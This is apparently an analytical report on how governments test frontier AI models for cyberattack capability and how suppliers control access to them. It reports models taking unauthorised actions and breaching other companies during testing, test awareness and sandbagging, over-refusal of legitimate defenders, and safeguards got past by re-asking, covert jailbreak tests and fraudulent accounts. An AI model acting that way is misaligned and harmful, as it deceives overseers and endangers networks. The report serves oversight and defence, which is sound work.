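| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

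With ten attempts per model, small differences mean little. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones could be partly luck. However, the later version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial equipment.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. If they are right, the marginal risk from Mythos Preview is smaller than its scores suggest. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI increasingly sees such abilities as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. Developers may therefore produce them without trying to.

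AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a human expert would need) that the model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. To keep results comparable, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Even within this limit, Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, so the tasks were too easy to measure its horizon properly.

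AISI responded by building Zero Energy, a network with much stronger security and no deliberate way in. It took five months to build, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Their only instruction was the goal. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

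A real company would be harder to attack than Zero Energy in some ways. Zero Energy had no human defenders, AISI had turned off one important Windows protection, and a configuration mistake let the models start with more access than AISI intended. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also notes that the models ran without their cyber safeguards. AISI adds in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a real attacker would first have to get into the network, then avoid its security team or act faster than it.

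The model could have done better with a larger budget or a person steering it, and AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, Help Net Security reports. But it doesn't regard the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

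AISI has published less about the later Mythos models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did modestly better than Mythos Preview in the company's own tests, and that Mythos 5.1 did at least as well as Mythos 5. AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI had tested Mythos 5 and recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, which shows that cyber tests can also reveal harm that no user asked for.

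### Chinese open-weight models

CAISI regularly compares leading Chinese models, most of them open-weight, with American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November 2025, CAISI judged that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American models.

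CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind the best American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Digital Today reported that the estimate combined nine tests in five areas and placed the model roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. On narrow cyber tasks, AISI found the same model comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was only five months older. A government worried mainly about cyberattacks would therefore overestimate its head start if it relied on the overall figure. AISI puts the cyber gap for recent open-weight models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

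The newest joint assessment, published in July 2026 and updated in August, covers Moonshot's Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) and AISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's average was close to the 16 steps averaged by Claude Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier. Kimi K3 also took over the whole network in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

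Kimi K3 was much weaker at the hardest work. In a test with 41 known security holes in browser software, it never gained full control of the target, whereas the best American models did so for 20 of the holes on average. By September, OpenAI reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on this test, based on the best of five attempts. OpenAI thinks the model may have memorized some old holes in training. But GPT-6 Astra also did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on holes that became public after its training data ended.

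Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks during the tests. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a task, asking again was usually enough to get AISI past the refusal. Users can therefore get these models to do almost everything they are capable of. Cost isn't much of an obstacle either, since AISI estimated that a long run on a cyber range cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

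The National Cyber Security Centre assumes that open-weight models take four to six months to catch up, and it expects them to have cyber abilities like GPT-6 Astra's during 2027. GPT-6 Astra was released on 3 September 2026, so that lag would end between January and March 2027. The forecast depends on open-weight developers being able to repeat the recent leap in ability, and AISI says its measurements do not predict whether they can.

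### How developers connect results to safeguards

Under OpenAI's framework, a higher rating brings stricter safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models as High in both cyber and biological or chemical risk. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in GPT-6 Astra, and by the release in September it had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

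A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important real systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Outside evidence at the time was mixed. The security company Irregular tested the model on 226 challenges with real software and hardware. It solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. But GPT-6 Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and OpenAI says Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. However, OpenAI's own researchers had watched the model break into the browser and the operating system. The later results on Zero Energy make the Critical rating more convincing, although they come from a small simulated network rather than many important real systems.

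A model rated Critical needs safeguards even when only OpenAI's staff use it, so the company encrypted stored copies, monitored every use in which the model had access to tools, and at first restricted internal use. For the public release, OpenAI reserved the most sensitive cyber abilities for vetted users and made the model refuse more requests from accounts that looked risky. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two less capable models from the same family, reached only High, and OpenAI gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors.

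Anthropic similarly divides chemical and biological risk into CB-1, which concerns known weapons, and CB-2, which concerns new ones. It treats Mythos 5 as CB-1 and judges it to be below CB-2, though much less clearly than earlier models were. An official who read only the rating would not learn that Anthropic also thinks Mythos 5 could, without safeguards, give significant help to well-resourced groups.

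Both companies decide for themselves whether their models have crossed a threshold, though outside testers contribute evidence. OpenAI's leadership also decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, after a recommendation from an internal safety group.

### How many people would try?

None of these tests measures how many people would use a model to do harm, even though the estimate of added harm rises and falls with that number. The tests also don't measure the damage from a successful attack, which depends on the victim.

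Even the rise in attackers' chance of success is only partly known. The models worked alone on Zero Energy, and Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much they could help a human attacker. A skilled group might have broken into the same network without AI, in which case the model would save it time but add little to its chance of success. Someone with no skills would gain much more if they could get the model without its safeguards and find a way into a real network.

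Almost any criminal could afford $168 for a run, but that is only weak evidence of how many would try, because people also hold back when they fear prison, have easier ways to make money or don't want to hurt anyone. The Straits Times mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These show that some people do try, but not how many others tried and failed. Suppliers could make a better estimate from refused requests and closed accounts on their own services, although one person can open several accounts. Nobody has such records for models that people run on their own computers.

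## How far can a government rely on the results?

A tester can find only what their access and time allow them to look for. Outside testers have often had little of either, and they usually need the supplier's permission to see a model before its release. Government testers also answer to politicians, who can replace their director or stop them from publishing.

### What testers get to see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides a tester's access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time.

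A tester with black-box access can send prompts and read the answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. The developer may also supply a version that doesn't refuse requests. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and lets the tester retrain the model on their own examples. With white-box access, the tester can inspect and change the model's internal states and examine its filters separately.

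The information covers the training data, the set-up in which customers will use the model, the developer's own test results, and the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three access levels:

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as the model's standing instructions | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
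| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial, such as a description of the developer's test methods | At least 20 working days | Models with large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full reports and transcripts of the developer's tests | More than 20 working days | Cases where the release decision depends on the results |

The 20-day figure comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In 2025, AISI and the testing organisation Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outsiders more than 20 days, and no outside tester who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They relied on public information available by January 2026, so some private arrangements may be better.

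They think companies can already achieve AL2, and some have provided parts of it. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, gave American and British government testers several versions of their filters, along with details of how the safeguards worked and their known weaknesses.

### How a tester can miss a dangerous ability

A false negative is a test result that misses an ability the model has. Suppose a model writes a working attack on a certain kind of server in 2% of attempts. A tester who has four days and a limit on requests tries 20 times. The chance that all 20 attempts fail is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so the tester will probably report that the model can't do it. A criminal who makes 200 attempts has a 98% chance of at least one success.

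The 2% success rate may be too low. Perhaps the model often refused, or the tester had no time to build software that lets the model run its code and correct its mistakes. With three more weeks and a version of the model that doesn't refuse, the tester might get it to succeed 30% of the time. At that rate, all twenty attempts would fail in fewer than one in a thousand tests.

Grey-box access also reduces the role of luck, because a tester who can see the model's probabilities can calculate how likely an answer is without asking the same question hundreds of times. But more of one kind of access doesn't always make up for a lack of another. A tester with only a week will struggle to use many internal reports, and some hidden weaknesses are very hard to find without looking inside the model, however much the developer reveals about it.

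Deeper access creates risks and extra work for the developer. Someone who can see word probabilities can work out details of the model's design, such as its size, and white-box access might let an attacker reconstruct some of the weights. A tester who learns how to get past the filters could leak the method, and a dishonest one could use a version without refusals for a real cyberattack. Testers who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The developer also has to spend staff time on supervision and may have to delay a release.

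Charnock and colleagues believe developers can manage most of these risks. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let testers work through an API or on its premises. It can give them temporary accounts, log what they do and have them sign confidentiality agreements, as companies in other industries do with auditors. These measures seem reasonable but are unproven for white-box access to closed models.

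### Who tests, and on what terms

CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

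Under the agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release. NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some on models that were still unreleased. Experts from other agencies can take part, and testing can take place in classified facilities. Developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets CAISI avoid one common cause of false negatives. NIST's announcement does not specify how much time testers get or whether they can look inside the models, so it is unclear which access level the agreements provide.

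CAISI has published few of its methods or results. In June 2026, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told it to stop publishing model assessments while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House officials had already told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements.

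The halt was partial. CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) summarises guidance that CAISI helped write in October on incidents in which AI agents break their operators' controls without being told to. But the administration has kept its wider testing plans secret. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in November the administration declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with a non-profit that had sued for information.

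Britain's AISI also depends on suppliers' cooperation and has no regulatory powers, so Anthropic could release Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. However, AISI has more money and staff than CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put AISI's funding in July 2026 at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. The ratios probably differ because Transformer includes a loan that raises CAISI's funds for the year from $10 million to $15 million. Both ratios imply that AISI has $80 million to $90 million a year.

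AISI also has more publicly reported findings than CAISI. According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. This may be because AISI ran better tests or because CAISI reported its findings privately.

### Problems that remain with good access

A model that fails a test may still be able to do the task. If it fails all of 20 attempts, its true success rate could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. It takes about 300 failures in a row to bring that upper limit down to 1%. Even then, the limit applies only to the prompts and tools used in the test, and somebody may later find better ones. This is why AISI describes its findings as a floor on what a model can do.

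Testers can reduce the risk of underestimating a model by retraining it on tasks similar to those in the test, to draw out more of its ability, and by testing it again after release as new tools appear. Officials can also set the threshold somewhat below the level of ability that worries them, so that a modest underestimate doesn't hide a model that has reached that level.

Successful attempts to get past safeguards are easier to interpret than failed ones. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. In less than 12 hours of testing, they got past the safeguards on all four and obtained information from each that could help with an attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). GAO agreed with Anthropic that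 it had run too few trials for statistical significance or for comparisons between platforms, but one success is enough to show that a user can get past a platform's safeguards.

Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In November 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs of this than before. A model that knows it is being tested might behave better than it would with real users. Apollo raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had rarely deceived anyone in its tests. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

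A tester who sees only prompts and answers may be unable to tell a model that can't do a task from one that is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Testers can make a test look more like ordinary use, check the model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging, and compare the results with records from real use. Retraining can also bring out abilities that prompting alone does not. Studies of open-weight models suggest that white-box access helps to uncover sandbagging, which is a strong argument for AL3.

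Tests also become less useful over time. Once the best models get nearly full marks on a test, as OpenAI's newest model did on AISI's Zero Energy network, the scores no longer show which model is more capable. If the test questions are in a model's training data, a high score may only show that the model has memorised the answers.

Testers can partly prevent this by keeping questions private. In July 2026, NIST unveiled a platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Trump went further in Executive Order 14409 and had officials classify the whole process for measuring cyber abilities. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But it also stops researchers, journalists and smaller AI companies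 from knowing where the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. The government could compromise by publishing the method and some retired questions while keeping the current questions secret. Secret tests can still become too easy, so testers also have to keep building harder ones.

The hardest step is translating a score into a level of risk. GAO's investigators concluded that their plans were largely viable, but that whether a real attack succeeded would depend on circumstances beyond the information the platforms supplied. The investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience, so the tests don't show how much the platforms added to what a determined person could have found anyway. Only an uplift trial would measure that, and estimating the risk would still require guesses about attackers and damage.

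Officials can at least compare a model's score with those of models already available. They can also ask for a record of how the model got its result. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations of AI agents, told the Associated Press that a test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake along the way.

### Who can put pressure on the testers

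Suppliers can limit independent testing firms' access or stop using those firms, as the Associated Press notes, so a firm that hopes to test the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. Government testers don't need suppliers' money, but they work for an administration that has its own interests.

In April 2026, the White House asked CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, to resign after four days. It had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. A former employee may well favour an old employer, but a rule against hiring former employees of AI companies would exclude many of the best testers. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety as of July, used to work for OpenAI.

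Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, although an official indicated that the appointment had always been temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and CAISI still had no permanent director in early November. By then the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

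Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the White House could bring CAISI more prominence and money. AISI's experience gives some support to the second view. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer judges that AISI has more influence across government than CAISI. But AISI regularly publishes its results, so outsiders have a better chance of noticing if its findings start to suit ministers.

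CAISI also has no permanent basis in law, which makes it easier for an administration to close or reshape it. The House Science Committee approved a bill to change this on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would provide $20 million a year, twice the current appropriation. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million, as reported in FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

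By 17 September, the bill had not reached the House floor. Obernolte said a combined package of AI bills could be eligible for a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A law would protect CAISI more if it also limited the president's power to dismiss the director and required the centre to publish its findings.

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA helps set the standard for cyber abilities and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors, because they don't depend on money from the developers. But they work under contract for the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA and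 buys a lot of AI, so they would be more independent of suppliers than of the government as a customer.

GAO is better placed in that respect, because it works for Congress and didn't need suppliers' permission for its covert tests. But it tested products already on the market, and covert tests of that kind can't reveal problems with a model before its release.

### What a result can justify

The strength of evidence officials need depends on what they want to do with it. Asking a supplier further questions takes little effort, so one worrying result is enough, even from a few black-box trials. GAO's findings easily justify asking all four companies how the investigators got through and what the companies have changed since, but not excluding one of the four from government offices, because GAO's tests can't show that it was worse than the others.

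A condition, such as vetting people before they can use a model's cyber abilities, can also shut out hospitals and researchers. Before imposing one, officials should have a result that testers have repeated often enough to rule out luck. The testers should have tested both the version customers will get and one without safeguards, and compared both with models already available. Officials also need some evidence that the condition would reduce harm. This will usually require something like AL2.

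Refusing a release or a purchase needs the strongest evidence, because it denies the model to everyone it would have helped. A second team should be able to reproduce the result, the supplier should have a chance to point out errors, and officials should be able to explain why attaching a condition wouldn't be enough. AL3 is most useful for these decisions.

A government may reasonably require a short delay on weaker evidence than usual when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, because nobody can reverse publication. The delay would have to end on a fixed date unless further tests confirmed the danger.

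Officials should be just as careful with a reassuring result. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and their tests would detect it 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the tests find nothing, there is still about a 15% chance that the model has the ability. If better access raised the detection rate to 95%, that chance would be only about 2%. An official who has only the weaker tests might therefore do better to ask for more access than to approve the model.

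## How do suppliers control who gets a dangerous capability, and do the controls hold?

Once testers find a dangerous ability in a model, the supplier has to decide who gets it and how to keep it from everyone else. Most suppliers now use some form of structured access, an idea the researcher Toby Shevlane set out in 2022. The developer offers the model's abilities through an interface it controls, so it can enforce its rules, monitor use and cut people off. Toh and Jain recount that other researchers later recommended staged release and gated access for the most capable models. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI applied these ideas to cyber abilities, and what customers could do with a model came to depend much more on who they were.

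### The layers of control

The supplier's first decision is whether to publish the weights. Keeping them private stops people from running the model without the supplier's consent, though not from misusing an account. But open weights also let people run a model privately, adapt it to a neglected language or audit it independently. In 2024, a US Commerce Department agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but advised the government to prepare to act as capabilities grew. Safeguards on a published model offer little protection. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing.

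In a staged release, a supplier gives access to a small group first and admits more people over time. The delay gives defenders a chance to repair security holes before more people get access. It doesn't prevent a dishonest person in the first group from misusing the capability.

Identity checks deter people who want to stay anonymous and make it harder for someone whose account was closed to open another. Vetting also covers what applicants do and how well they protect their own systems. A criminal with a clean record or a convincing front company may still get through, and an employee of an honest firm may later sell access. Attackers can also take over an approved account. OpenAI has tried to prevent this by requiring individuals in its programme for cyber defenders to use hardware security keys from September 2026 (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026).

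Suppliers can give different users access to different capabilities. A member of the public might get help repairing a security hole, while a vetted tester also gets help proving that someone could exploit it. This limits criminals who have ordinary accounts, but not those who get approved for the highest level of access.

Filters on requests and answers stop people who ask openly for something harmful, and often those who copy a published jailbreak. Skilled people with time to experiment are harder to stop. Filters also block some legitimate work. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reported that many cyber defenders have met high refusal rates across frontier models.

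Suppliers monitor accounts for patterns across many requests, each of which might seem harmless. Monitoring can catch people whom vetting and filters missed, though sometimes only after the model has helped them. It also requires records that some customers don't want a supplier to keep.

All these controls depend on the weights staying on the supplier's computers. Restricted computing systems and limits on staff access make the weights harder for outsiders and employees to steal. Well-resourced states are the hardest attackers to stop, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists them among the threats to developers.

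Adding a control does not always add protection, because suppliers often relax one control when they add another. A vetted user gets the model with some filters removed, so the supplier has to rely on vetting and monitoring instead of those filters to prevent misuse. Approving the wrong person for this access is therefore more serious than giving them an ordinary account.

### Anthropic's Mythos and Fable

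When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026, it gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing security flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

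On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, from more than 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations whose software many others depend on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, presumably because a careless one would give attackers an easy way to reach the model. By then, the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws.

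In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards good enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public, calling its new safeguards robust enough in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had been working on them for months, so the change was probably less sudden than it looks. But AISI had only a brief initial period to test them.

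Fable 5 launched with filters for biology, chemistry and attempts to copy its abilities, similar to those that pass cyber requests to Opus 4.8. Users got a notice whenever Opus answered instead. Anthropic set the filters cautiously, and at first they diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, mainly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

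In June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, because a US order barred foreign nationals from using them. Mythos 5 later returned for a set of American organisations. In September, Anthropic released updated versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and loosened the public model's cyber filters. Anyone can use Fable 5.1 to find security holes, but the filters still send requests for exploits, the code that takes advantage of a hole, to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its programming tool can expect about 60% fewer interventions from the cyber filters. Some of that reduction comes from allowing more kinds of work, so it does not mean that the filters make 60% fewer mistakes.

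By late November, the restricted model was Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two ways to apply for access. Security teams apply through the Cyber Verification Program, and biologists through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval for biology doesn't remove the cyber filters, so someone posing as a biologist gets no extra help with hacking.

### OpenAI's trusted access

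OpenAI admitted far more people than Anthropic, which had about 50 partners in April 2026. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, had started in February with automated identity checks for individuals. In April, OpenAI was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). OpenAI did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wanted clear, objective criteria that computers could increasingly apply. But it gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, its most permissive model at the time, only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

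In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers under the name Daybreak. Blue is for everyday defence, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking repairs. Red is for advanced work, such as proving that a security hole can be exploited. By late November, OpenAI had set the following rules:

| | Standard account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | General public | Approved adults, companies and governments | Approved businesses, with a few exceptions |
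| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval needed |

OpenAI considers who an applicant is, how they intend to use the model, the risks, and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A large contract doesn't guarantee approval. Users may work only on systems that they own or have permission to test. After OpenAI approves a company, an administrator still has to switch on the reduced refusals for particular staff or projects, so employees don't all get them automatically.

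Approved users can't pass their access on to customers. OpenAI makes an exception for selected partners, which can build its cyber models into their own security products and services, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. This lets a small firm benefit without applying for access itself, but OpenAI depends partly on the partner to know who is using the model and why.

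The tiers make a large difference to what OpenAI's models will help users do. In August, OpenAI measured how often its models would answer advanced requests, such as help with combining several exploits or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0% under Red, compared with 57.3% for the previous cyber model. These are rates of answering, not of successful attacks. Blue users get almost no more help with this kind of work than users under standard safeguards, so OpenAI's protection depends heavily on whom it admits to Red.

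### How well the controls hold

Anthropic has published the most detailed results for filters. It offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, which would make Fable 5 behave as if it had no safeguards. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. Fable 5 also complied with none of the harmful cyber requests that an outside partner tried, with and without 30 published jailbreak techniques. However, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in its short test.

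These are good results, but they leave room for a determined attacker. If testers found universal jailbreaks at a steady random rate, 1,000 hours without one would still be consistent with a rate as high as about one every 330 hours, at 95% confidence. A criminal group could easily spend that long. The partner's test also used single requests, while a real attack may take a long conversation. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make the remaining ones take enough time and resources that it can detect them before people use them widely.

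For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside organisations and automated tests from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category. GAO ran its covert tests before Fable's release, so they show how weak ordinary safeguards were in spring 2026 but don't measure Fable's safeguards.

Filters also flag many more honest users than criminals. Fable 5's filters flagged fewer than 5% of sessions. Suppose they flagged 50,000 of a million sessions (5%), and 100 of the million were malicious. Even if the filters caught all 100, only one in 500 flagged sessions would be malicious. Closing every flagged account would therefore be unreasonable, and passing the request to a weaker model is a sensible compromise.

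There is much less evidence about vetting. According to a VKTR headline, an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" days after its launch. If so, limiting access to a short list of partners didn't keep outsiders out. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's programme description gives the number of applicants refused or later expelled. Without such figures, officials can't estimate what share of skilled criminals get in.

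Reports of misuse show that some people get past the checks on ordinary accounts. In September 2026, Anthropic described how several actors had used Claude for weapons development, cyber operations, surveillance and fraud, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Such reports show that monitoring finds some misuse, but they don't show how much it misses, and a supplier may report more cases than others only because it searches more thoroughly.

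Account checks also need to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a better model's answers and so acquires some of its abilities without stealing the weights. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for this. A group organised on that scale can evidently get around checks designed for individual customers. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic closed one publicly known route for new accounts, but at first left existing accounts unaffected to avoid disrupting customers. Distillation also undermines the filters, because whoever trains the copy can leave them out.

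Monitoring also has gaps. Some business customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data. Anthropic is building a system that stores the data on the customer's own infrastructure and checks it automatically, with the customer doing any human review by default. Until that system is available, eligible customers in the Cyber Verification Program who already have such an agreement can keep it when they use Mythos 5.2. Anthropic therefore has the fewest records on some of the users with access to the most dangerous capabilities. It may know these customers well, but it would have less evidence to examine if one of their employees misused the model.

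Checks on customers don't control what a model does inside the developer's laboratory. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that during testing in 2026, models acted outside their developers' control and breached other companies. To prevent such breaches, developers need to contain the model itself.

### Anthropic's pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting and preventing misuse. The good test results for Fable 5.1 are consistent with this pause, because filters that are adequate for one model may be inadequate for a stronger one, and a jailbreak test does not measure how well a supplier spots misuse spread over weeks.

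Amodei also delayed training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company has set up restricted computing systems for the most sensitive weights and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Fixing that many issues shows that Anthropic is working on the problem, but also that its systems had many weaknesses, and we can't tell from the count how many remain.

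The pause applies only to Anthropic. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). The pause will therefore prevent much harm only if Anthropic's next model is well ahead of rivals' public models.

### How long a limit can last

Even perfect controls on a hosted model lose much of their value once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable one. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag hosted ones by four to seven months in cyber abilities. In the essay announcing the pause, Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

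Mythos Preview appeared in early April 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, they would match its cyber abilities between early August and early November. They may match some abilities sooner than others. In July, Kimi K3 could occasionally take over a simulated network but was still far behind at the hardest exploits.

On these estimates, Glasswing's first partners had a head start of four to seven months, and those that joined on 2 June had two to five. The public could not use a Mythos-class model from Anthropic to look for security holes until September, when the head start was nearly or already over. Until then, people outside the programme could use older models or apply to OpenAI, but many defenders got very little of the time that the limit was meant to give them.

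Defenders also need time to use what they learn. Models now find so many security holes that Anthropic considers the bottleneck to be checking, reporting and repairing them. A hospital that got access two months after a model's release and took three months to install the repairs would finish five months after the release. That would be soon enough if open-weight models took seven months to catch up, but a month late if they took four.

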